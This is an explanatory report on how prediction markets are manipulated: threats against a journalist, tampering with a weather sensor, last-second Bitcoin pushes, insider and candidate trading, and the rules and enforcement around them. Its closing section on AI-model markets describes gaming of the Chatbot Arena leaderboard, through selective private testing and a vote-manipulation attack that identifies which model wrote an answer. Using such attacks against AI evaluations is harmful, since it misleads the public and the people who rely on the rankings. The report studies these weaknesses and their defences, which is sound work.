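When a question depends on what the press reports, one journalist's report can decide a large bet. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian of *The Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh, injuring nobody. Polymarket had a market on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and its rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Fabian (2026), in *86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life*, puts the bets on that date at more than $14 million, and CTech's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* gives a total of $23 million.

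People who had bet on No wanted Fabian to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. They began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree, and a bettor offered another journalist part of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Finally, in a message that The Washington Post (2026) reviewed, a man calling himself Haim claimed that Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000, described Fabian's family and gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

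Polymarket condemned the threats. It said it had banned everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities. This punishes people who are caught, but a banned trader could open another wallet. When Fabian's newspaper asked whether the company could do anything to prevent such threats, its spokesperson didn't answer.

Requiring confirmation from several independent sources would make it less useful to threaten any one of them, but a strict requirement can produce the wrong answer. TradeSports, the exchange where Bush's price collapsed in 2004, once listed a contract on a North Korean missile test that needed confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department refused to comment on where it had flown. The contract therefore resolved No, and traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost their bets.

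### Heating a thermometer

Settling a question with a measurement instead of a reporter's account makes it harder to influence the result through threats, but it can make tampering easier. Polymarket settled its bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the temperature recorded by the sensor jumped and then quickly fell.

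For the second date, one trader had bet $119 that the temperature would pass 64°F, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader made a profit of $21,398 and so must have paid about half a cent per share. The bet was 20 times the size of the trader's usual bets. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The French weather service inspected the equipment and filed a complaint about tampering. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* says the sensor was easy to reach from a public road. The use of a hairdryer is only a theory, and the police had not announced who was responsible when these reports appeared in April.

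Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. According to dev.ua, it did not cancel the suspicious contracts or refund the losers. The new sensor may be better protected, but the market still depends on a single instrument. If Polymarket used the middle reading from three stations, heating one of them would usually have very little effect on the result. But the result would no longer match any official figure, which matters to a business that uses the market to insure against the weather at one place.

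In August 2026, Kalshi announced that The Weather Company would supply the data to verify some of its weather markets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets* (Gil, 2026) describes these markets as much harder to insider trade on. Insider trading is a different risk from tampering, and how well the arrangement prevents tampering depends on how many instruments The Weather Company uses for each result.

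### Moving Bitcoin for ten seconds

The best-studied case of interference with a data source involves the price of Bitcoin. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched five-minute contracts that pay $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end is at or above its price at the start. A new contract opens every five minutes. Chainlink, a service that supplies outside data to blockchains, calculates the price from trading on many exchanges. Until August, Polymarket settled each contract by comparing a single reading at the start with a single reading at the end.

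Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, explain how a trader could exploit this. Here is an example with invented prices:

1. Bitcoin starts at $70,000. Just before the close it is at $69,990, so Up looks likely to lose and costs 8 cents. The trader buys 10,000 Up shares for $800.
2. In the last ten seconds she buys $1.5 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, trying to push the price above $70,000. Other traders keep prices on different exchanges close together, so Chainlink's figure rises too.
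3. If the push works, her shares pay $10,000. She then sells the Bitcoin. If she loses 0.05% on it, including fees, the push costs her $750.

She doesn't need to succeed every time. With a one-in-three chance, she expects to collect about $3,300 for an outlay of $1,550.

Manipulators could sometimes win a Polymarket bet by moving Bitcoin's price slightly in the last few seconds of a five-minute window, because the price typically moved just 0.066% over the whole window. This was possible even though the Bitcoin market was much larger than the betting market. In a typical window, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 of Polymarket's one-dollar shares.

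Dai and colleagues couldn't observe anyone's intentions, so they looked for traces that manipulation should leave. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% compared with the period before Polymarket offered such contracts. The increase was almost four times as large when the bet was still close to even, when pushing the price was most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in other windows, whereas there is no reason to expect a reversal when real news moves the price.

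They then divided the imbalance in the last ten seconds of each window by its typical size earlier in the same window. They labeled the 10% of windows with the highest ratios, 1,613 out of 16,073, as manipulated. The ratio uses neither the odds on Polymarket nor the result, so the method doesn't select windows because the underdog won. The labeled windows were more common at night in Europe and America and on weekends, when less money is needed to move Bitcoin.

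The table shows how often the underdog won when the late trading favored it, compared with how often it won in normal windows. The last two columns cover the period after Polymarket changed its settlement rule in August:

| Favorite's chance before the close | Feb–Apr, normal | Feb–Apr, push for underdog | Aug–Oct, normal | Aug–Oct, push for underdog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
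| 60–70% | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% | 2% | 3% |

The bottom row is the most striking. Before the change, when there was a late push against a side that traders considered nearly certain to win, that side lost a third of the time instead of one time in a hundred.

The buying on Binance does not look like market makers on Polymarket protecting themselves against losses, which would be an innocent explanation. A firm that has sold many Up shares will lose money if Bitcoin rises, so it might buy some Bitcoin to offset the loss. But when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the value of the shares, so the firm has little to protect against. It would also have bought the Bitcoin gradually as it sold the shares, not in a burst at the end.

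### Who won and who lost

Dai and colleagues used Polymarket's blockchain records to calculate each wallet's profit. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five of the manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Only 821 of about 243,000 wallets met this test.

| Group | Manipulated windows | Normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
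| Market makers | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Everyone else, mostly small traders, together lost about $4,700 in each manipulated window, compared with about $220 in a normal one. Market makers lost much less, perhaps because they withdrew many of their offers when a window was close to even and about to end.

The $8.2 million comes from the November 2026 version of the paper. An earlier summary by SMU, the Singapore university where Yu works, gave about $1.28 million. Even the newer figure is only a rough measure of profit from manipulation. The researchers chose the 821 wallets partly because they had made money in these windows, so the group probably includes traders who were lucky or who noticed the pushes and bet alongside them. The total also leaves out Polymarket's fees and whatever the manipulators lost on Binance. The evidence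 that pushes changed results is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers classified the wallets.

Small traders may also lose because market makers distrust late buying. In Dai and colleagues' theoretical model, Binance's market makers can see that someone has bought Up shares, so they suspect that any late purchase of Bitcoin is an attempt to push the price up, and they raise their prices less in response. Genuine late buying is therefore less likely to carry the price over the line. In one example, an ordinary trader pays 50 cents for a share with only a 47% chance of paying out.

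### Longer windows and average prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled the same way but was largely free of manipulation. The imbalance on Binance rose by only about 7% in the last ten seconds, and the price did not reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues explain that Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price, so the same push is less likely to change the result.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Price movements tend to grow with the square root of time, so after fifteen minutes Bitcoin is typically about 1.7 times as far from its starting price as after five. That makes a very close finish about 40% less likely, which seems too little to explain a fall from 50% to 7%. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute launch, when fewer traders may have thought of the trick.

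Dai and colleagues posted their paper on June 30, Bloomberg covered it on July 15, and Polymarket announced a new rule on July 30. Since August 14, Polymarket has settled the five-minute contract by comparing the average price over the 60 seconds before the window opens with the average over the window's last 60 seconds. If a trader raises the price by $12 for the final ten seconds, the closing average rises by only $2.

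Under the new rule, late pushes no longer helped the side they favored, as the table of underdogs shows. The figures before and after aren't fully comparable, because the researchers measured the favorite's chance 10 seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one. The other signs also faded. Late trading no longer moved Bitcoin's price unusually far, and the increase in the imbalance fell to 13%, from 30% in the months just before the change.

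Dai and colleagues also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the switch. Over an equal period afterwards, those wallets made $8,000 in such windows. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, since people chosen for their past winnings tend to do worse later. The researchers found little evidence that anyone had adapted by spreading a push over the whole minute.

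This is one of the most clearly successful patches platforms have tried, and its drawbacks are small. The main one is that the contract no longer pays according to the closing price, so someone who correctly predicts that Bitcoin will end higher can still lose if it rises only in the last few seconds. Longer windows cost an exchange more money, because traders seem to like fast bets and the exchange can run three five-minute contracts in the time of one fifteen-minute contract.

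### Rewriting the missile question

The market that led to the threats against Fabian is a good example to rewrite. The rules he quotes said it would resolve Yes if Iran "initiates a drone, missile, or air strike on Israel's soil" on March 10, in "Israel Time (GMT+2)". Intercepted missiles and drones didn't count, even if they landed in Israel and caused damage. The passages he quotes don't say whose report would settle the matter. Here is one way to improve it:

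> **Will an Iranian warhead hit Israel on March 10, 2026, according to at least two of three named sources?** A hit means that a missile or drone launched from Iran, or a bomb from an Iranian aircraft, reaches the ground or a building in Israel with its warhead still attached or explodes there. Falling fragments do not count. The hit must occur on March 10, Jerusalem time. Israel includes East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights, but not Gaza or the rest of the West Bank. The sources are the Israeli military, Reuters and the Associated Press. The question resolves Yes if at least two of them have reported a hit by noon on March 17, each from its own information, and have not withdrawn the report. Otherwise it resolves No. Staff will publish a provisional answer that day and consider objections for 48 hours before paying anyone.

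Each change deals with a particular weakness:

| Change | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the time of the hit | A missile launched just before midnight can land the next day | Someone has to establish when it landed |
| Asks whether the warhead arrived | A damaged missile can still fall and explode, so "intercepted" is open to argument | Telling a warhead from fragments may take an expert |
| Defines Israel | Traders and officials disagree about its borders | Some readers will object to any definition |
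| Says "Jerusalem time" | Israel's clocks move to GMT+3 in late March, which would make the old wording contradict itself on later dates | None |
| Requires two of three sources | Threatening or bribing one reporter can't change a Yes to a No if the other two sources confirm the hit | A real hit may have only one confirmation |
| Sets a deadline for reports | Bettors can't keep demanding corrections forever | Later evidence doesn't count |
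| Allows objections before payment | Staff can correct a mistake while they still hold the money | Winners wait nine days |

Traders can also see from the new title that they are predicting what the sources will report. If the true chance of a hit is 60% and one hit in ten goes unconfirmed, the fair price is 54 cents. A reader who takes that price as the chance of a hit will underestimate it by six percentage points.

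## Dealing with insiders and people who control the outcome

Even a question with clear wording, a fair judge and a tamper-proof data source can attract people who know the answer in advance. Some have confidential information, like a soldier who helped plan a raid, and others control the outcome, like a candidate who can quit a race. In *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) call the first problem informational risk and the second structural risk.

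Trading on confidential information usually makes the price more accurate, so it isn't strictly an incentive exploit, even if it is illegal. But someone who controls the outcome can profit by making a good forecast wrong.

### What control is worth

Suppose a market on whether a candidate will quit uses Manifold's fixed-payout formula, and its pool began with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares. Traders have pushed the price of Yes down to 5%, which is the right probability given what the public knows. The product of the two quantities is still 1,000,000, so the pool now holds about 4,359 Yes shares and 229.4 No shares. If someone spends m on Yes and the candidate quits, her profit is:

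profit = 4,359 − 1,000,000 / (229.4 + m)

The more she spends, the closer her profit gets to 4,359. But an insider who finds out the candidate's plans can make this profit only if he is going to quit, which happens one time in twenty. If he is staying, she can make at most 229 by buying No. Her average profit is therefore at most 0.05 × 4,359 + 0.95 × 229 ≈ 436. The candidate, however, can make up to 4,359 at any time by quitting.

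| Price of Yes | Most an insider can expect to make | Most the candidate can make by quitting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 800 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 436 | 4,359 |
| 1% | 199 | 9,950 |

When a market is confident and right, inside information is worth little on average, but control over the outcome is worth a lot. Suppose a market gives a candidate a 5% chance of quitting a race. He can profit by betting that he will quit and then quitting. Whether he does so depends on how much he wants to stay in the race. If he quits for the money, the forecast turns out badly, even though more research into his campaign would not have improved it. If traders expect this, they will raise the price, but the price will then partly reflect the market's influence on his decision.

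Adding liquidity helps against price manipulation but makes this problem worse, because a pool ten times the size multiplies the reward for quitting by ten. Capping each person's stake helps, although someone who spends PredictIt's old limit of $850 on shares at 5 cents each can still make about $16,000 before fees.

People who control an outcome don't always do harm by betting on it. A candidate who bets on herself to win has one more reason to campaign hard. But if she can trade freely, she can later sell that bet and back her opponent, which would give her a reason to lose. Bettors can also pay someone else to change the outcome, as they apparently did when the rapper Soulja Boy deleted his tweets.

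### The case for and against insiders

The argument for letting insiders trade is that prices become accurate sooner. If a market is meant to inform the public, a bet from someone who knows the answer is more useful than many guesses. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) gives a possible example, in which Kalshi's bettors predicted the winner of the latest season of the television contest *Survivor* with remarkable accuracy. The show airs months after filming, so many people already knew who had won, though nobody has shown that they placed the bets.

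But insiders don't have to reveal everything they know. In the example above, someone who knows the candidate will quit can make half the maximum profit by spending 229, which raises the price only from 5% to 17%. Readers would still think the candidate was likely to stay. Buying more would earn more but might attract attention.

Something similar may have happened before American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026), prosecutors say a soldier turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on Polymarket. If he held his shares until they paid out, he paid an average of about 8 cents for each dollar he collected. The price therefore stayed low for much of the time he was buying, and people following the market learned little from what he allegedly knew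 about the raid.

Insiders can drive away other traders by making it more expensive to trade. Suppose a market maker thinks an event has a 50% chance, and one in ten of her customers already knows the answer. The other nine buy Yes or No at random. If the event is going to happen, 55% of her customers will buy Yes, and if it isn't, 45% will. When a customer buys Yes, the market maker should raise her estimate to 55%, so to break even she has to charge 55 cents for a contract that pays $1. If three in ten customers are insiders, she has to charge 65 cents. An ordinary trader who believes the chance is 60% will then stay away, and the price won't reflect his opinion.

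There is little evidence that insider trading drives other traders away from real exchanges. Kalshi still had huge trading volumes in the third quarter of 2026, after months of stories about insider trading, so traders in general have not left. But most of them bet on sports and may not care whether insiders traded in markets about Maduro.

Insiders can also leak secrets by trading. If the price of a contract on a raid had jumped to 90% the night before, the target could have seen it too. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) included information leakage and insider misuse among the factors for judging contracts in its June 2026 proposal, according to the law firm Akin's *CFTC Proposes New Framework for Regulating Prediction Markets*.

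Finally, a bet may influence the decision it is about. The campaign group Public Citizen argues that election and geopolitical markets are especially vulnerable because candidates and officials are "calling the shots". There is good evidence that such people bet on events they can influence. It is much harder to establish whether anyone has changed a serious political decision to win a bet, because only the person who made the decision knows the reason.

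I think the case for letting insiders trade is strongest when they have no duty to keep their information secret and can't affect the outcome. An example is an analyst who works out from public flight records that a raid is coming. American law also allows this kind of trading.

### What American law forbids

The main rule, the CFTC's Rule 180.1, forbids intentional or reckless deception in connection with swaps and several other kinds of transaction. The CFTC considers event contracts to be swaps, a type of derivative. The rule doesn't require traders to disclose everything they know. As Levin and colleagues explain, trading on private information generally breaks the rule only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty of trust to its source.

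Commodities law on insider trading is more permissive than the law on shares, because people use commodity markets to protect themselves against risks they know about. A farmer who knows her own harvest has failed can buy wheat futures before her neighbors find out, but an employee who promised to keep figures secret generally can't trade on them.

The rule fits people who control the outcome less well. A candidate who secretly plans to quit can't steal that information from himself. He may still be guilty of manipulation, especially if he misleads the public about his plans. Kalshi avoids the problem with a much broader rule, which Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) quotes in full. It bans anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Here is how the two rules would probably apply to four people:

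| Trader | CFTC Rule 180.1 | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst who predicts a raid from public flight records | Allowed | Allowed |
| A soldier who learned of the raid under a secrecy agreement | Forbidden, as misuse of confidential information | Forbidden if he has any influence on the raid |
| A candidate who secretly plans to quit and bets on it | Not insider trading, but possibly manipulation | Forbidden |
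| A paid aide who learns of the plan and bets on it | Probably forbidden, as misuse of confidential information | Forbidden |

Kalshi's rule is easier to enforce because the exchange doesn't have to prove deceit or a breach of trust. But read literally, it would stop a voter from betting on her own senator's race, since her vote has some influence on the result. Kalshi evidently doesn't enforce it that way, so traders have to guess how much influence is too much.

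Polymarket's rule seems closer to the law. Shana Bautista, who runs its investigations, told NPR that the terms of both its sites forbid trading on "information that you have a duty to protect". That rule covers the soldier and the aide, but it doesn't by itself cover the candidate.

Manifold is far more tolerant, letting people bet on their own behavior and on questions they will settle themselves. They usually risk nothing worse than a bad reputation. This is reasonable because mana is play money, and few people would change an important decision to win it. However, the price of a Manifold market on someone's personal plans may depend mostly on that person.

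### Candidates who bet on themselves

Kalshi's best-known cases involve politicians. In February 2026 it fined a candidate for governor of California $2,246.36 for trading on his own candidacy and suspended him for five years. On April 22 it announced penalties for three congressional candidates. SiliconANGLE's *Kalshi suspends three congressional candidates for making bets on their own elections* (2026) reports that Matt Klein of Minnesota and Ezekiel Enriquez of Texas settled for about $530 and $780. Kalshi fined Mark Moran, who was running for the Senate in Virginia, $6,229.30 and suspended him for five years.

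Kalshi said the difference was because one trader had refused to accept responsibility. The Washington Examiner's *Kalshi cracks down on candidates abusing platform as Pritzker targets insider trading* quotes a statement in which Kalshi said that candidates could influence a market by staying in or leaving a race, and that it would punish trades of any size.

Kalshi kept finding violations after the penalties it announced in April. In August it suspended three more candidates for three years each, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. One was the timeshare billionaire Stephen Cloobeck, who Kalshi said had bet $10,000 on his abandoned campaign for governor of California. Another, the North Carolina congressional candidate Laurie Buckhout, said, "I bet on myself. Literally. It was a dumb mistake". It is unclear whether these bets came before or after the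 April announcement, so they can't show whether it deterred anyone.

### George Santos goes to the airport

George Santos, a former congressman with a conviction for fraud, provides the clearest example of a trader exploiting his control over an event. Kalshi had a market on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Akin reconstructs what happened from the CFTC's order:

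1. From February 12 to 22, Santos bought Yes shares.
2. On February 22 he asked his followers on X whether he should wear a sober suit or a bedazzled one. The price of Yes rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his Yes shares at a profit.
3. On February 23 he posted that his trip had become a nightmare, and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and it rose again.
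4. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying No shares, which were now cheaper.
5. On the day of the speech he posted that he was watching it from an airport television. The price of No rose, and he sold at a profit.

The other traders were sensible to rely on the man's statements about where he was going, since such statements are normally the best evidence. Better research would hardly have helped them, and more money in the market would have let him earn more.

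Kalshi noticed the trades, investigated them and referred them to the CFTC. On July 31 the CFTC settled its first case of alleged manipulation in a prediction market. Santos agreed to return about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of $17,500 and stay off CFTC-regulated exchanges for three years. He did not admit wrongdoing (Foley, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*, 2026). In August Kalshi fined him a further $71,356 and banned him for life.

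Kalshi's fine probably matters more than the regulator's. Suppose someone who gets caught has to return her gain and pay a penalty. Leaving aside bans and embarrassment, cheating has a negative expected value only if:

chance of getting caught > gain / (gain + penalty)

For the CFTC's settlement alone, this threshold is 17,500/35,000, or 50%. Adding Kalshi's fine lowers it to 16%. The threshold is higher in the case of Gabriel Perez, the president's former teleprompter operator, who used advance notice of speeches to bet on which words the president would say. In a settlement that regulators announced by August 2026, he gave back more than $100,000 and paid a $65,000 fine, which reflected his cooperation. At those amounts, a fine like his deters people only if they expect to get caught more than about 60% of the time.

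### Prosecutions

The risk of prison changes this calculation. The first criminal trial to test this is that of Gannon Van Dyke, the Special Forces master sergeant who allegedly bet on Maduro's removal. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include commodities fraud, wire fraud and theft of government information. The most serious fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. On April 23, 2026, the CFTC brought a parallel civil case against him, its first insider-trading complaint about event contracts, according to Lowenstein's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*.

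Prosecutors say he had signed agreements not to disclose details of his secret operations, which would supply the duty of trust that Rule 180.1 requires. In August they opposed his request to dismiss the indictment. The case went ahead, but Tupikova (2026) reports in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that whether his contracts were swaps was left for the trial. If they weren't, the commodities charge would be hard to sustain, while charges such as theft of government information would presumably depend less on the answer. Jury selection began on December 7, and Fisher (2026) expected opening statements the next day in *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*.

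In May prosecutors also charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer, with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using internal data to bet on Google's annual ranking of popular searches. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance. In Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, lawyers at Akin suggest the case may clarify how far American authorities can police foreign trading. This matters to Polymarket because most of its suspicious bets are likely to be on its international site, where the American regulator has less power.

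### How exchanges look for insiders

An exchange's records show who traded, when and how much, but not what the traders knew. Investigators therefore look for unusually large or well-timed bets by people connected to the event.

Kalshi's team searches social media, employment records and other public information for such connections. It also compares its customers' names with the payroll records that campaigns file with the Federal Election Commission, and blocks people who appear in them from trading on elections. Kalshi began more than 200 investigations in 2025 and says it began even more in the first three months of 2026. In June, Kalshi also began requiring traders in sensitive markets to verify where they worked, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

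By July, Kalshi said it had blocked dozens of campaign staffers since May. At least one staffer still traded and showed NPR records of the trades. WHYY's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* points out that campaign filings name only some of the staff, so a block based on them will miss people. The filings also won't help if a staffer gives inside information to a friend or uses a relative's account.

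Polymarket hired Bautista, a former FBI official, in June 2026. Before the midterm elections she had a team of 16 and a system that combined trading records with social media, campaign filings and data from banks and cryptocurrency companies. The system produces an alert when a customer triggers enough warning signs. One pattern she described is a burst of trades from four or five new wallets that all use the same device.

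In late October, NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reported that her team had referred at least two investigations to the CFTC, according to a person familiar with them. NPR did not name the traders, and the outcome of the referrals is unclear. Bautista said the system was producing hundreds of alerts a day. If that means 300, and all 16 people spend eight hours a day reviewing them, each alert gets about 25 minutes. Most must be false alarms or receive only a quick look.

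Identity checks make these measures more useful because they let an exchange compare customers with staff lists, stop a banned trader from opening another account, and give prosecutors a name. But they don't reveal whether a customer is getting confidential information from a friend in the army.

Polymarket's international site still lets people trade anonymously. Bautista told NPR that her team had never had a case in which it couldn't "potentially" identify the people involved. But her team investigates only the trades it notices, and a careful insider could avoid notice by dividing a bet among several wallets, using separate devices and keeping each bet small. Outside researchers can spot a new wallet that bets $30,000 on a coup, but they usually can't tell whether its owner had inside information or was just lucky.

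Exchanges also have mixed motives for policing insiders. A scandal can damage their business, but insiders pay fees and make prices more accurate, and investigations cost money. NPR reports that most of the criminal cases began with referrals from Kalshi and Polymarket, so enforcement depends heavily on how hard the companies look for insider trading.

### New federal rules

The CFTC approved two relevant rules at the end of 2026. One, approved on November 23, changed how exchanges report data on event contracts. Tupikova (2026) says in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that it will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities under a new system that starts on January 29, 2027. This should help the CFTC find suspicious patterns without waiting for referrals, at least on the exchanges it supervises.

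On December 4 the CFTC approved a test for whether contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct are against the public interest. For each contract it reviews, the agency will weigh benefits such as price discovery against the risks of manipulation and insider trading. It had proposed a blanket ban on such contracts in 2024 but withdrew the proposal in February 2026. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that a review must begin within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

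The test distinguishes broad sports results from individual actions within a game, which one player can easily control. The distinction is sensible but applies only to the listed subjects. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that a contract now "involves" a listed subject only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. A contract on whether a president will leave office might therefore fall outside the test, since he could resign peacefully. The market on Santos's travel plans would almost certainly fall outside it. The CFTC has separately warned that contracts depending on one person's actions may be easier to manipulate, but Akin notes that many such contracts remain available.

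Other authorities may still step in. In October 2026, Stephanie reported in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* that the Securities and Exchange Commission was also watching for insider trading, with contracts on company earnings an obvious concern. Members of Congress had introduced bills to restrict prediction markets, but none had become law by June. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether states can ban Kalshi as an illegal gambling business, and the Supreme Court will probably have to decide.

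## Forecasting AI progress on these platforms

The platforms differ a lot in how much they ask about AI. ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, included 722 questions from Metaculus, 372 from Manifold and 914 from Polymarket. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a breakdown of these questions by subject. Science and technology, the category where most AI questions would fall, made up 24% of the Metaculus questions, 18% of Manifold's and less than 2% of Polymarket's.

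Metaculus asks questions such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. The exchanges tend to offer markets on races between companies. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported in mid-October that Polymarket's traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%.

Most of these markets are small. The figures below come from two pages on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades (*Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November*), and from Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February* and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*.

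| Polymarket question | Volume | Traders |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026? | $10,000 | 89 |
| Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of November 2025? | $293,000 | 685 |
| Which company will have the third-best AI model at the end of February 2026? | $233,000 over 25 contracts | not given |
| What will Anthropic be worth when it goes public? | $319,000 over 7 contracts | not given |

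The top row dates from June 2026 and may cover only a recent period. If Struct counts shares instead of dollars, as Polymarket's own figures did, its total will overstate the money traded on a long shot like Mistral. But even the largest of these totals is less than one eight-thousandth of what people traded on the midterms.

In early November, for example, Polymarket displayed a 7% chance that Anthropic would be worth between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A Yes share cost 11.1 cents and a No share cost 96.8 cents, so anyone selling Yes would have received only 3.2 cents. The 7% was the midpoint between the buying and selling prices for Yes. Prices are easy to move when that gap is so wide, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment suggests that a small change could last for weeks.

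### Settling bets with a leaderboard

"Best AI model" needs a definition, and Polymarket uses the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models. It works like this:

1. A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it.
2. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them.
3. The site gives every model a score, chosen so that the gaps between scores fit all the votes as well as possible.

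The chance that model A beats model B in a vote is:

1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins 53%. The top few models are often close together, so small effects can decide a bet.

People tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so the site offers "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores. In November 2025 Polymarket ran two markets on the leaderboard, one with style control off and one with it on, so a different company could have had the top model in each. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?* describes the market with style control on.

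The rules for ties have improved. In Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, a tie goes to the company whose name comes first in the alphabet, so Google would beat xAI. For the end of 2026, Polymarket will compare the unrounded scores before using alphabetical order. But it still relies on a single reading at noon on the last day, as it did with Bitcoin before August.

The companies being ranked can influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined the site's records and found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each measured score had a typical error of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. This error shrinks as new votes arrive, but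 a market that settles soon after a launch may use the inflated score.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 30%. That matters because companies can train on what visitors ask. In one of the researchers' experiments, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a test with similar requests. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

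In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Meta had exploited the leaderboard by gaining a high rank without offering the public a better model. Because Polymarket uses the leaderboard as a resolution source, it is exposed to this weakness and cannot remove it by changing its own code.

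Bettors could also interfere with the rankings themselves. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy, and then vote for a favorite. In a simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. The researchers worked with the site's developers to add defenses, and no bettor is known to have tried the attack.

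One Kalshi market pays according to which company leads the coding table on LiveBench, which grades answers automatically instead of by vote and regularly rewrites its questions so that models can't memorize them. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes the market in late August, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by 85.99 to 83.94. Traders were offering almost 60 cents for contracts on Anthropic being ahead on December 31. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic only a 35% chance, slightly less than they gave OpenAI.

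This market has a different flaw. Kalshi listed nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if any other company wins. This was a real possibility, because Abacus.AI was in fifth place and had no contract. The panel put the chance of an unlisted winner at 9.5%. If traders agreed, the nine prices should add up to about 90 cents, and a reader who scaled them up to a dollar would overstate every company's chances by a tenth. Kalshi could fix this by adding a contract for "any other company", much as Augur let people trade Invalid. Three of the nine listed contracts, for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, had no bids.

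### Staff who know the launch date

Seven of the eight panelists thought a new coding model from OpenAI was the most likely thing to change the LiveBench race. Many people at OpenAI would know whether one was coming. A company that tests private versions on a leaderboard also learns before the public how its next model ranks.

Knowing a release date in advance is worth money even when the company has little chance of winning. Meta's price in Polymarket's best-model market rose from about 1.5 cents to 3.5 cents after it released its Muse Wonder models in October 2026. Someone who knew the date could have bought the day before, sold the day after and more than doubled their money, though perhaps not on a large bet.

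There are few confirmed cases. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI did not name the person or the trades. It said its policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in May also worked for an AI company, but the charges concern a ranking of popular searches, not AI models.

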